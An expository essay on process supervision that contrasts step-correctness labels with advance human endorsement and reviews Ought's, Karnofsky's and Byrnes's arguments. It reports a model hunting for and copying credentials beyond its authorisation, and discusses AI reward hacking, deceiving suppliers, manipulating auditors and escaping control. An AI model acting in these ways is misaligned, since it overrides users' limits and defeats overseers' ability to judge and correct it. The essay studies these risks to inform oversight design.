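# Step Correctness Labels and Human Endorsement of Methods in Process Supervision

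## What a label on a reasoning step can mean

Process supervision is a way of training AI systems on judgements of the separate steps of their work, whereas outcome supervision uses only a judgement of the final result. A mathematics teacher supervises the process by marking every line of a solution, and the outcome by checking only the final answer. Researchers have used process supervision mainly to make language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, better at mathematics. Some writers on AI safety want it because they hope it will keep capable systems to methods that people understand and accept.

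Both uses rest on labels that a person or a program attaches to steps. A label may mean that the step is correct, or that a person who didn't yet know the outcome would approve of working this way. The two meanings are easy to confuse because good methods and correct steps usually go together in ordinary schoolwork.

### Steps, rewards and reward models

A language model that faces a hard question usually writes out its working before it answers. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) call this text the reasoning trace. It is a sequence of steps, one to a line, and the last step gives the final answer. More generally, a step is any unit of a model's work that somebody can judge separately. Some models work as agents, carrying out tasks with tools such as a search engine or a command line, and their steps are actions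 such as sending a query or deleting a file.

Judgements enter training mostly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt earns a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that attempts with high rewards become more likely. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), this is how the company's reasoning models learn to produce a long chain of thought before they respond. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the outcome reward for a problem $x$ and an answer $y$ as

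$$R_{\text{out}}(x,y) = 1 \text{ if a checker accepts } y, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise,}$$

and the process reward as a sum over the $T$ steps of the trace,

$$R_{\text{proc}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(x, z_1, \dots, z_t),$$

where $z_1, \dots, z_t$ are the steps so far and $r_t$ is the score for step $t$ in the light of everything before it. Outcome rewards are cheap wherever a program can check the answer, but a single number for a hundred lines does not show which line went wrong. Process rewards carry more information and cost more to collect. They are also easier to exploit when the designers have chosen the scoring rule badly. The general name for such exploitation is reward hacking, which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, define as achieving a high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it.

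People cannot score every step of every attempt, so developers often train a second model to do it. Paid labellers judge the steps in a sample of traces, and a process reward model (PRM) learns to predict their judgements on new traces. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns to predict whether the final answer is right. Either model can supply the reward in reinforcement learning or rank finished solutions so that a developer can keep the best. As Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) point out in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, the resulting system is only as reliable as the reward model. Safety writers use the broader term "overseer" for any person or system that supplies the approval used in training.

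Checking individual steps matters because right answers often rest on wrong reasoning. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 traces in which three leading models worked through difficult physics questions. Of the 154 traces that reached the right answer, 24 contained a false step. Those 24 made up about 22% of the 107 traces with an error. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning from a supplied text, 49.5% of the traces with an error reached the right answer. A check of the final answer would have passed every trace, in either study, that had both an error and a right answer. The gap between the two percentages means little, because the tasks and the definitions of a bad step differ.

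### Three quantities

Step correctness means that a step is true or valid, given the problem and the steps before it. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) calls a step erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what precedes it. Yeadon and colleagues looked for the first step that asserts something untrue, whether it misstates the question, gets the physics or mathematics wrong, or misreports what the model wrote earlier in the trace. Under their rules, trying an approach, finding it inadequate and dropping it is not an error, and leaving out a proof is not in itself a false step. Many datasets have no labels after the first error. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues give the usual reason in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), that correctness becomes ambiguous after that point. If line 8 is false and line 9 follows from it, line 9 has no obvious label.

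Advance endorsement is a person's approval of a method or an action, given without knowing its result. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay from Ought, a research organisation that builds AI tools for reasoning, gives the example of an AI that advises a business. Its developers could train it on business returns, which favours decisions that look good in hindsight. Or they could train it to imitate decisions that look good to a human supervisor in advance, after a thorough examination with whatever tools help. Farquhar and colleagues similarly require that approval in their own method not depend on directly observing what the action led to. An overseer can still use forecasts, for example to turn down a product launch because it will probably lose money, but can't wait for the accounts before judging.

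The correctness of a step, such as a line of algebra, does not depend on who reads it, even if labellers sometimes mislabel it. Advance endorsement depends on what the overseer knows and considers permissible, so two competent overseers can disagree about a plan while agreeing on every fact in it.

A further quantity often passes for step correctness. The success estimate is the share of continuations from a step, sampled from a model, that reach the right final answer. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) takes the underlying probability as its definition of a step's quality:

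$$q_t = \Pr(\text{final answer is correct} \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_t).$$

Gadetsky and colleagues warn in a footnote that the literature uses "process reward model" both for models that predict eventual success and for models that predict step correctness. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, want to distinguish the two and would call the first kind a value model. They object that estimates of eventual success depend heavily on the model that finishes the solution, which may reach a right answer after a wrong step or a wrong answer after a right one.

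Confusing the probability that a step is correct with the chance of eventual success can produce misleading solution scores. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, given that the steps before it are, then the product of the scores is the probability that the whole solution is correct. Lightman and colleagues score solutions with such a product. Now suppose the scores instead estimate the chance of reaching the right answer, and a flawless three-step solution to a hard problem gets 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0. The product is 0.35, a low score for a correct solution. Each estimate already accounts for the risk in all the remaining steps, so multiplying them counts the same risk several times. Zhang and colleagues recommend using only the last score in that case.

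Success estimates also cannot replace advance endorsement, because they come from continuing the work and seeing how it ends. Farquhar and colleagues say that their condition on approval rules out several automatic methods of labelling steps.

### Where correctness and endorsement part

A model asked to sum the whole numbers from 1 to 100 proposes to pair 1 with 100, 2 with 99, and so on down to 50 with 51. It notes that this makes 50 pairs that each add up to 101, then writes 50 × 101 = 5,500. The product is 5,050, so a labeller who checks correctness marks that line wrong. But anyone who knows the pairing method would approve it, including the plan to multiply, both before and after seeing the error. The success estimate at that line depends on the solver that continues from there. It is zero if every continuation copies 5,500 into the answer, and 0.25 if two continuations in eight check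 the product and correct it.

In the opposite case, a step reaches a correct result by an invalid method. Striking out the 6 in the numerator and denominator of 16/64 leaves 1/4, which is correct, but doing the same to 16/65, which is about 0.246, gives 1/5. Among fractions smaller than one with two-digit numerators and denominators, the method works only for 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98, apart from trivial cases such as striking the zeros from 10/20. Nobody who understood fractions would endorse it, but a sampled continuation that starts from 1/4 has a good chance of finishing correctly.

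The correctness label here depends on how much the model wrote down. The line "16/64 = 1/4" is true and passes, but "the 6s cancel, so 16/64 = 1/4" contains a false claim about mathematics, and a strict labeller should reject it. A validity label can therefore catch a bad method in mathematics if the method is written out and the labeller judges the inference as well as its result.

Even that remedy can fail for actions. OpenAI reported that its 2026 model GPT-5.6 Sol was managing a remote object-tracking job that could not read its files in cloud storage. The model searched hidden stores of login credentials on the local machine, copied access tokens to the remote one and restarted the job. The user had asked it to keep the work running, but had not authorised it to look for credentials or move them between machines. Suppose the model had written out its reasoning: the job has stopped because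 it lacks a valid token; this machine has one; the job will run with a copy of that token; therefore copy it. Every statement could be true, the argument is sound as a forecast of what will get the job running, and the success estimate would be high. A person responsible for those machines would still refuse, for reasons unrelated to whether the statements are true. In its tests of coding agents, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent more often than its predecessor did, though still at low absolute rates.

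### Four questions to put to a label

Published safety arguments for process supervision rely on judgements of reasoning steps, and researchers have built large collections of such judgements. A judgement can mean that a step is correct or that people endorsed its method in advance, and we need to know which meaning the arguments require and which the data contain. The wording of a paper may not settle this. Lightman and colleagues list as an alignment advantage that process supervision rewards models for following "a human-endorsed chain-of-thought", and a page later they describe their labellers' task as labelling the correctness of each step. To find out what a particular label means, we need to ask four narrower questions about each argument, dataset and experiment.

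1. What does the judge assess, a statement or a method?
2. By what standard?
3. What did the judge know of the result?
4. How does training use the judgement?

The 1-to-100 sum shows why it matters what a labeller is judging. A single line of a trace can contain both a method, "multiply the number of pairs by the sum of each", and a false statement, "50 × 101 = 5,500". A labeller who can give the line only one label has to decide whether it applies to the method or the statement.

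Standards for calling a step correct vary. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, gives an action +1 if it is factually correct and clearly advances the task, 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little, and −1 if it is incorrect or harmful. It judges harm by the effect on task progress, so the copied access token might well earn +1, because it got the job running. Labels can still disagree when the definition is shared and careful. Yeadon and colleagues compared physicists' labels with those from a structured debate between AI models, and the labels agreed on whether a trace contained an error 79.3% of the time. When both methods identified a first false step, it was the same step in only 51.4% of cases.

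Knowing the result can change a judge's verdict on the same steps. Yeadon and colleagues showed this with seven AI models acting as judges. They gave the judges traces with a faulty argument and a wrong answer, and told them that the answer was known to be correct. The share of traces in which the judges reported an error was 66 percentage points lower than when judges had the true answer. When the judges instead received sound traces with a false "correct" answer, reports of errors rose by 58 points, and in 82.9% of the new cases the judge placed the supposed error at a step inside the argument. People may be less affected than these models, but a label on a specific step can still rest mostly on knowledge of the answer. For step correctness, this is a source of bias that careful procedure might reduce. Advance endorsement excludes it by definition, because the approval must be given before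 the result is known.

Lightman and colleagues used their labels to train a reward model that picks the best of many finished solutions, and deliberately did not use it to train the model that wrote the solutions. In reinforcement learning, labels train the model that does the work, and the rule for assigning credit also matters. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward plus the rewards that come later. Farquhar and colleagues count only the action's own reward, which may include the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be. Under the ordinary rule, an action can therefore earn credit that no judge of that action gave it, because it helped bring about a later reward.

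## Ought's 2022 argument for judging work in foresight

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought published *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* in April 2022. The business advisor mentioned earlier comes from its opening part, "The spectrum". Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the funder Open Philanthropy, and researchers at OpenAI later cited the essay to support their own proposals.

In a summary posted the same month, Ought defined a process-based system as one that divides a task into pieces people can understand and supervises the reasoning steps directly. An outcome-based system is trained end to end, meaning that a score for the final result adjusts every part at once. The definition of a process-based system has two conditions, one on how designers build it and one on how they judge it, and a system can meet one without the other. For example, every line a single language model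 writes can be labeled even if no one has divided its task into understandable pieces.

Stuhlmüller and Byun start from cases where people trust work before seeing its results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it. Archaeologists trust an age for the first stone tools because they can date the layer of sediment around them. Stuhlmüller and Byun claim that AI systems trusted in this way, which they call process-based, would have three benefits. Developers could use them for tasks where outcomes are unavailable, the systems would have no outcome measure to game, and less of their computation would be beyond human understanding. They add that entrenched architectures are hard to leave, especially outcome-based ones, and that in 2022 either kind might still prevail. They conclude that developers should push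 towards process-based systems early.

### Three ways to train a business advisor

The advisor recommends trades, product launches and hires. The essay describes an outcome-based version, which learns from business returns, and a process-based version, which imitates actions that look good to an overseer in foresight. It also describes a mixed version, which also imitates actions that people chose in foresight. But when several actions look about equally good, a black-box predictor, whose workings nobody can follow, picks the one with the best forecast for the long-term metric.

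Suppose the advisor recommends an honest subscription service, and it loses money because a competitor launches the same week. Training on returns penalises that recommendation, although nobody could have predicted the launch. Another service earns well because customers can't find the button to cancel, and training on returns rewards the advisor for recommending it. An overseer judging in foresight would get both cases right, provided she noticed that customers couldn't find the button. Step correctness labels could not replace her approval, because the reasoning step "customers who can't cancel will keep paying" is true and would be labelled correct.

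In the mixed version, her protection depends on how many options the predictor can choose from. Suppose that one proposal in 1,000 that passes her review has a flaw she cannot see, and that this flaw lifts its forecast above every sound proposal's. With $n$ independent proposals to choose from, the chance that the predictor picks a flawed one is

$$1 - 0.999^n,$$

which is 0.3% for three proposals and 63% for 1,000. Stuhlmüller and Byun write of "several" actions, which keeps the risk small. With several thousand, the advisor would in effect be an outcome-based system with a human filter in front.

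### What endorsing a method involves

The essay's other worked example is a literature review on whether iron supplements would help or harm the person asking. The reviewer first clarifies the question, including what kind of iron and which benefits matter, and how she will decide. She then searches for papers and checks whether each study addresses her question in people similar to her, whether it is a randomised trial (which assigns treatments by chance) or an analysis that pools such trials, and whether its risk of bias is below her threshold. She throws out every study that fails a check and summarises the rest. If none remain, she relaxes the question and searches again. The authors admit that this process is far from great.

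Some of these steps have correct answers, such as whether a trial assigned its patients at random. But the facts about the trials don't determine how much bias is acceptable, or how far to relax the question. Suppose five trials tested a supplement. The two that found a benefit lost 18% and 19% of their participants, and the three that found none lost between 21% and 25%. If the reviewer excludes trials that lost more than 20%, only the favourable ones remain. A reviewer who has seen the results can pick the limit that gives the answer she wants, and every statement in her review will still be correct. Approving the limit before anyone has seen the results prevents this, and medical researchers register their analysis plans in advance for the same reason.

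At a public question-and-answer session in August 2022, Ought showed how a system might break down one such check, "Was this a double-blind study?" In a double-blind study, neither participants nor researchers know who is getting which treatment. The question about participants leads to a question about whether there was a placebo, and at the bottom of the tree of questions a model determines whether a particular paragraph states that there was. A labeller can quickly check that answer, but a correct answer does not show that the tree contains the right questions. A trial of two active drugs in identical capsules can be double-blind without a placebo, so a program that treated "no placebo" as "not blinded" would misclassify it even if it read every paragraph correctly.

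In practice, it is hard to keep results out of the choice of method. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, describe process supervision as imitating human steps or rewarding "human-endorsed steps". They wrote a procedure for deciding whether a medical trial used a placebo, modelled on how they read papers themselves, and accuracy on 48 test trials rose from 71% to 98%. But they refined their procedures by running them on examples with known answers and changing whichever step caused each failure. This is a sensible way to build software, but it meant that by the end they were approving a method whose results they had seen. Their sense of good method also did not predict what would help. They had combined two approaches, identifying the groups in each trial and checking every paragraph for signs of a placebo, and almost all the gain came from checking the paragraphs.

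### Tasks without outcomes

Stuhlmüller and Byun say that outcome data is somewhere between expensive and impossible to gather for tasks such as long-range forecasting, policy and AI alignment research. Success estimates can't be used for these tasks, because computing them requires the right final answer. Step correctness is enough when the steps are deductions, since valid steps from true premises guarantee a true conclusion, but a thirty-year forecast of a vaccine's effects contains few deductions. A labeller can check the rate of side effects over the past ten years, but has to judge the method to decide whether that record supports a forecast for the next thirty.

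Training that rewards only correct steps also gives a useful step no advantage over one that is true but pointless, such as 2 + 2 = 4, so something else has to reward progress. Where outcomes are unavailable, the natural candidate is a person's judgement in advance that a step is worth taking. The claim therefore depends on advance endorsement to choose the steps, though correctness labels can check whether what they state is true.

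A commenter on Ought's summary objected that human brains seem mostly outcome-based and fairly inscrutable. A manager's sense of which launches are promising, for example, comes largely from launches she has watched succeed or fail. When she endorses a launch in advance, she doesn't know its result, but she still draws on what earlier results taught her. The objection matters most for the tasks Ought cares about, such as thirty-year forecasts, because few people have made enough of them and seen the results to learn which methods work.

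### No outcome measure to game

Stuhlmüller and Byun argue that nobody can specify an objective such as avoiding side effects that people would dislike if they understood them. Developers therefore use proxies, which do not fully distinguish what seems good from what is good. As AI systems improve, they optimize these proxies harder. If compromising a sensor or corrupting an institution is the easiest way to score well, Stuhlmüller and Byun expect AI systems to do so eventually.

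Uesato and colleagues explain how process supervision removes this incentive, using the example of an assistant that deals with the same users repeatedly. If the reward is total user satisfaction, the assistant can gain by steering users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users rate each action separately, the assistant may still steer them, but training does not favour this because the steering action gets no credit for the better ratings that follow. Uesato and colleagues also warn that a person evaluating a step may judge it by how it turned out, which would make the reward depend on outcomes again.

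Correctness labels from people who had not seen the results would remove the incentive too, because a step's results could not raise its label. But they would not penalize a harmful action such as copying the access token. A developer who wanted useful actions as well as true statements would need another reward, and rewarding results would bring back the measure that the system could game. Approval in advance can reward usefulness without that measure, and can also rule out harmful actions.

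Approval is still a measure, however, and a system trained to earn it may learn to make proposals look better than they are. This risk is lower for the business advisor because it imitates actions that people approved, instead of searching for whatever would please the overseer most. But the essay also allows training on human feedback for each subtask, which carries a greater risk. Its description of process supervision as "safety by construction" is therefore too strong if the overseer's approval is the only safeguard.

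### Computation that nobody understands

Stuhlmüller and Byun also want to limit what a model does out of sight between one judgement and the next. They worry about failures of inner alignment, in which a trained system pursues aims other than those its designers intended. They think these failures are most likely when a model can hide extensive knowledge, comparable to new branches of science that people can't follow. A model has less room to hide such knowledge when it has less black-box computation and less unreadable memory.

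Neither label sets such a limit. A labeller may find every line correct, and an overseer may approve every action, even while a huge network does most of its thinking outside the written steps. Uesato and colleagues caution that a written trace does not necessarily represent a model's internal reasoning. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised a similar objection in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (2023). He had first read the essay as promising that people could see what the AI was doing. He argues that developers can plan what they do in training and deployment, but can only hope that the printed steps are the only relevant process. He adds that Ought's version may depend on restricting the black-box processing.

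That restriction has to come from building the system out of components whose roles people understand. Stuhlmüller and Byun use MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi at expert level, to show that naming the roles is not enough. One of its networks turns observations into states, another predicts the next state, and a third predicts how good a state is and what to do next. Training adjusts all three together to maximise reward, so the predicted states need not correspond to anything a person would recognise, even though the design looks like a readable model of the game. Ought would instead train each component on its own small task. Reppert and colleagues describe making sure that written reasoning contributes to the answer by passing it to a separate model call that has no other information from which to solve the task.

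A participant in the August session worried that the components might be misaligned, and asked why a limit that made them safe would not also make a whole system safe. Ought replied that smaller models are less likely to scheme unnoticed, and that well-specified tasks make it easier to collect relevant feedback and probe for failures. This is a reasonable answer about the components, but the participant also worried that the assembled system might be very effective at something nobody wanted. Sound components do not rule that out, so someone also has to endorse the way they fit together.

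Researchers can now measure part of this hidden computation. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure the length of the longest chain of operations, each depending on the one before, that a model can perform between points people can read. For the language model Gemma 3 27B, they calculate an upper bound of 11,662, treating each token (a word or part of a word) that the model reads or writes as readable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a more specific rule for what counts as readable and find that depth has grown slowly in models with downloadable weights. Developers can calculate depth under this rule before training starts. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not change it, even if the written reasoning becomes illegible, so labels of either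 kind would normally not change it.

The measure covers only part of what Ought wanted to limit. It allows any amount of parallel computation, and a shallow component may still have a role nobody understands. It also depends heavily on what people can read. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that revises a block of text over many passes. The upper bound on its depth is 28.6 times that of a comparable Gemma model if its intermediate states are unreadable, and 1.1 times if they are readable.

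Limits on hidden computation may also considerably reduce an AI's ability. Byrnes says that if each stretch of unread thinking were small, he would stop worrying that the AI might behave well only until it could turn on its overseers. But he would also doubt that an AI limited in this way could do much useful work.

### The pull of end-to-end training

Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that, on any one metric, "you could almost always do better through end-to-end training". A developer starts by dividing the task into meaningful components, then adjusts them all to raise an overall score. The score improves, but soon nobody can interpret the components separately. Computer vision and language processing both went this way, and Stuhlmüller and Byun expect strong pressure for most digital systems to follow. In 2023, Reppert and colleagues, including both of them, wrote that outcome-based training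 would "eventually crush" process supervision on performance without infrastructure to support it at scale.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) later proved that, if the training data covers the relevant situations well enough, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from judgements of steps. This weakens the argument that step labels reduce the data needed for learning. Ought's argument is different because it concerns tasks where outcomes are missing or the available measure is a poor guide to what people want.

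Part of Ought's reply is that not every system needs to be purely process-based. If most systems are mostly process-based by the time AI transforms the world, with small amounts of outcome-based training, they think "we're likely in good shape". They also expect that if early advanced systems cause trouble, people will switch to process-based ones for the most important uses, provided somebody has already learned how to build them.

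Ought also suggests that an advanced process-based system could keep itself process-based. One component might propose changing some weights because tests show better results, even though the change would make the system harder to interpret. Another component would weigh the benefits against the drawbacks and reject the change, because every component must keep a role that makes sense apart from the overall goal. Ought acknowledges that this protects only individual systems and assumes a fairly sharp distinction between components that have a clear role and those that don't. This safeguard also needs a standard other than correctness, because the component that rejects the change may fully agree that it would improve the results.

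## Karnofsky's proposal to audit each step before it is carried out

In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022), Holden Karnofsky built on Ought's essay. Like Stuhlmüller and Byun, he wants people to judge an AI's actions before it takes them, but his proposal does not require limiting the hidden computation behind them. The AI may think for hours in ways nobody can follow, provided that it can't affect the outside world during that time and that training rewards it only according to a person's judgment of the action it then proposes.

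Byrnes needed many hours and a 7,000-word comment thread to work out that Karnofsky was proposing to audit each step before it is carried out. This was partly because, as Karnofsky admits in *All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies*, he wrote the original passage poorly. He had not meant that developers should let an AI raise money, hire analysts and run experiments, and then evaluate the plan it produces.

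### Harm that training rewards by accident

Byrnes's running example is a project to make cheaper lidar, the laser sensors that some cars use to measure distances. Suppose a company gives this project to an AI and rewards it a year later, with more reward for a cheaper sensor. In the third month, the AI poses as a customer to get a supplier's confidential price list, and nobody notices. The list helps make the sensor cheaper, so the reward also makes the AI more likely to pose as a customer next time. Because each success earns more reward, the AI may become bolder and better at concealment over many projects, until it has the money, influence or computing power to escape control.

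Karnofsky wants to prevent this gradual process. Byrnes distinguishes it from a harder problem, the "treacherous turn", in which an AI that never sought power during training suddenly does so in pursuit of a long-term goal. Karnofsky's proposal is not meant to solve that problem. He told Byrnes he hopes only that unintended behaviour may not appear if training never specifically reinforces it, even where the AI has the opportunity.

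The gradual process is still a serious danger. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a later essay, discusses training that rewards outcomes on long tasks that involve influencing the world. Its author had earlier estimated a 20 to 25% chance that such training would select for misaligned agents with catastrophic results, his highest estimate for the three threats he considered.

### The procedure

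Karnofsky's shortest description is a loop: the AI thinks about what to do next for a limited time, does it, and repeats. With the details that he and Byrnes add, it works like this:

1. The AI thinks in isolation. It may read a stored copy of the internet, but it can't send data out or talk to anyone.
2. It proposes a step that it cannot take from inside, such as a task for the staff, or an email that a simple script could send.
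3. Usually the step simply goes ahead, with no effect on training. In a small random share of cases, the developers stop first and audit it. They have the AI generate alternative steps, question it at length about its reasoning, and decide which alternative they like best.
4. That judgement adjusts the model, but only for the thinking it did since it completed the previous step.

Judging each step in advance would not be enough without the limit on credit in item 4. Suppose auditors rate proposals from 0 to 10. They give 2 to an email in which the AI poses as a customer, and 6 to an honest request for prices. The dishonest email would get the price list, which would raise the ratings of the AI's next three proposals from 5 each to 8. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds these later ratings to each email's score, so the dishonest email gets 2 + 24 = 26 and the honest one gets 6 + 15 = 21.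 Training would favour the deception even though the auditors disapproved of it and judged every step in advance. Under Karnofsky's rule, the scores stay at 2 and 6, so training would favour the honest request.

The audits shape what the AI learns, but they are unlikely to stop any particular harmful act. If developers audit 1% of steps, they examine about ten steps in a project of 1,000. A harmful proposal therefore has a 99% chance of being carried out without an audit, although the AI gets no reward for it. Byrnes points out that leaving most steps unaudited also lets the AI work in the world by itself most of the time, which an AI in permanent isolation could not do.

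Karnofsky and Byrnes disagreed for a while about how much isolation the proposal requires. Karnofsky said it was "not at all about boxing", the field's word for cutting an AI off from the world. Byrnes answered with the example of an AI that has free, unmonitored internet access while it prepares its first step. It hacks a website to read a paywalled textbook on cutting manufacturing costs, uses what it learns to propose a better first step, and gets a high rating. Training has then rewarded the hack, even though the auditors judged the proposal in advance. Karnofsky replied that developers could withhold browsers and other tools only while the AI generates alternatives for an audit. At other times it could act freely, since its actions would be open to audit. On either account, training must not reward work that includes actions in the world that nobody could have judged.

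### Five hours that nobody sees

Karnofsky told Byrnes, who had first assumed otherwise, that the proposal doesn't restrict how much hidden processing happens between one printed step and the next. He also said that its benefits don't depend on interpretability, the study of how to read a model's internal workings. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that brainstorms for five hours, completely out of people's view, and then proposes to send a certain email. By Karnofsky's definition this is still process-based supervision, as long as the AI had no internet access or human contact while it brainstormed.

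Suppose the email asks a mirror manufacturer for a quote. In its second hour, the AI multiplied two numbers wrongly and concluded that mirrors make up 40% of the sensor's cost, instead of 14%. A labeller who checked step correctness would reject that line. The auditor sees only the request for a quote and approves it, because it costs nothing and will bring in the real price. Training has slightly reinforced some bad arithmetic, which may make the AI less useful, but it has not rewarded any harm in the world.

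Five hours of flawless reasoning could show that the supplier sends its price list to customers without checking who they are, so a message from a plausible customer would get the list. The labeller would mark every step correct, but the auditor should still refuse the resulting email. Karnofsky's argument therefore depends on advance endorsement of the proposed action. It doesn't require the reasoning behind the action to be correct or anyone to see it.

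The ambiguity of the word "step" obscured this for much of the exchange. Byrnes asked how many steps it would be if he sat on his couch brainstorming for an hour and then wrote down a plan. He suspected Karnofsky of using "step" sometimes for any amount of processing that ends in a plan people can inspect, and sometimes for a piece of work too small and simple to contain dangerous scheming. Karnofsky said he did not intend the second meaning at all. In the example, then, the email counts as a step, but the five hours before it do not, because nobody judges them.

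Auditors ask about the reasoning to decide whether to approve an action, not to check step correctness. For example, an auditor might ask why the company needs a quote for mirrors before deciding whether to approve the email. A false statement in the answer would count against the proposal, but the auditor would still be rating the action.

According to Byrnes, Karnofsky got the idea mainly from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In 2014, Christiano described approval-directed agents, which choose the action they expect an overseer would rate highest after long consideration. In one version, the overseer can enter the actual ratings after the action, when he might know what happened. Karnofsky's audits rule this out because they take place before each step is carried out. Byrnes notes that the proposal is now also called MONA, the method that Farquhar and colleagues later formalised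 and tested.

### Auditors who can be misled

Byrnes concludes that the procedure solves its intended problem, because training can't favour power-seeking in the outside world if all the work that earns credit happens in isolation. He considers one way this could fail. The AI might slip out of isolation a little, without any particular intention, find something that improves its next proposal, and earn reward for it. He calls this far-fetched, or at least easy to prevent with ordinary computer security. However, GPT-5.6 Sol searched a machine for credentials that nobody had offered it. This suggests that small excursions of this kind are not far-fetched, and the argument depends on preventing them.

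The procedure trains the AI to propose steps that look better to auditors than they are. Byrnes expects the AI to begin by explaining clearly why each step is worthwhile. Since better-sounding explanations earn higher ratings, they would gradually become more elaborate and then subtly manipulative. Where auditors can't check the facts, they would become outright disinformation.

Karnofsky accepts this and describes it as the worst that the procedure reinforces, but he argues that a habit of overselling proposals is not the sort of tendency that leads an AI to take over the world. In *Success without dignity* (2023), he contrasts training an AI to do what humans think they want with training it to do whatever produces a seemingly good outcome. He thinks the first approach, which judges each step, is noticeably less vulnerable to some of the key risks. Byrnes is inclined to agree, since manipulating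 an auditor into giving a high score is much less bad than manipulating her into helping the AI escape, but he worries that skill at one kind of manipulation might carry over to others.

This reply is good enough for the AI takeover Karnofsky has in mind, but many harmful actions are far less severe. A company still loses money if it buys the wrong factory because its AI oversold the purchase. Endorsement also protects people only from what the auditor can recognise. If she can't tell that the AI is posing as a customer in an email, because it has told her that the company has an account with the supplier, she will approve the email and training will reward it. Checking whether the AI's factual claims are true would help her judge the action.

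### Goals that no audit rewarded

The proposal leaves aside Byrnes's more serious worry. He thinks a capable AI would probably come to care about what happens after the next audit, even though no audit ever rewarded it for that.

Auditors prefer proposals that they expect to work, so an AI that wants good ratings has to forecast what its proposals would lead to. Those forecasts will usually agree with the ratings. An AI that cares about how the lidar turns out will therefore propose much the same steps as one that cares only about the next rating, and training will reinforce both. Byrnes grants that training would push against the AI ever accepting a worse rating now for the sake of something later. But a capable AI might find itself in a situation unlike any in its training, where its long-term aims and the auditors' wishes diverge, and might succeed at the first attempt, before training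 could correct it.

Byrnes thinks the unseen hours of brainstorming make this worse. An AI gets better ratings if it plans ahead, invents new strategies, works out how the auditors will react and knows what it is confused about, so training builds most of the abilities a dangerous plan would require. The AI develops them in isolation, but Byrnes sees no natural barrier that would keep it from using them outside.

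Better labels would not remove this danger, because until its aims diverged from the auditors', such an AI might make only true statements and propose only actions that deserved approval.

Karnofsky agrees that this could happen, but he thinks it noticeably less likely than trouble from rewarding unintended outcomes. When Byrnes compared the AI to Rose, a very smart person shut in a box who might be out to get her captors, Karnofsky objected that the comparison assumed the conclusion, because Rose already has aims of her own and the training is meant to make dangerous aims less likely to form. He also argued that developers could stay as vigilant about everything else as they would have been without the audits, so adding them should help on balance. He had debated a related question with Nate Soares, a more pessimistic AI safety researcher. In *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment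 difficulty* (2023), he calls the difficulty possible but much less likely than Soares believes, at least under some imaginable ways of training.

Much of the disagreement is about how developers will build the AI. Byrnes would mostly share Karnofsky's optimism about a system that learned almost entirely by imitating human text, with only a tiny amount of reinforcement learning. He expects such a system to plan only in human ways for human ends, and people don't typically plan coups against humanity. But its safety would then come from the imitation, and long stretches of unreadable brainstorming might undo that. He also doubts that such training can produce an AI powerful enough to transform the world. Karnofsky maintains that his argument works even for an AI trained only by reinforcement learning, as long as all the rewards come from such audits. Examining the audit procedure can't settle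 this disagreement, which is about what a model learns beyond the behaviour that earned reward.

### The cost in ability

Byrnes feels most strongly about the loss of capability. He suspects that an AI trained this way might be unable to do anything significant, even if the training worked as intended.

He compares the AI to a strange employee. Each time she writes an email, she believes that the world will end just before she presses "send", and that her boss will then judge whether sending it would have been right. The world does not end, and she starts the next email with the same belief. Ordinary employees may be lazy or indifferent to the company's success, but they care at least a little about what happens after they send an email. Under Karnofsky's procedure, consequences matter only so far as the auditor foresees and has an opinion about them.

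The auditor's knowledge limits what the AI can learn to do. Suppose an AI designing an aeroplane proposes to ask the bolt supplier what temperature it tempers its steel at. This may be an excellent question, but an auditor who has not followed the design can't know that. Since the AI gets no credit for advancing the project, she has to pick out the useful question from perhaps 1,000 or a million similar ones, rather than only confirm that it is reasonable. If she can only narrow 1,000 questions down to 20, and training leaves the AI equally likely to ask any of those, it will ask the useful one 5% of the time.

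She could do better by repeating the work that led up to the proposal, but this quickly becomes expensive. Suppose a project has 1,000 steps of equal cost, developers audit 1% of them, and each audit means redoing everything up to and including that step. The expected cost of the audits, counted in steps, is

$$0.01 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 1000) = 5005,$$

or about five times the cost of the project itself. Byrnes has this sort of trade-off in mind when he doubts that thorough enough audits would be practical.

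Proposals to gather information are also difficult to audit. The AI might say that it is unsure how to calculate the legal limit for certain laser pulses, and ask to buy the official safety standard for $225. The auditor can check the price and whether the standard covers the question, but not whether the AI is really unsure. It may have already worked out the answer and be saying whatever earns a good rating. So training can teach the AI to ask for information that would seem useful to an auditor, whether or not the AI lacks it.

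Auditing would also rule out good actions whose reasons people can't follow. Byrnes's example is move 37 by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. Many experts at first thought the move was a mistake, and an auditor with their understanding of the game would have rated it poorly. Giving auditors more time and help from other AIs would reduce this problem but not remove it.

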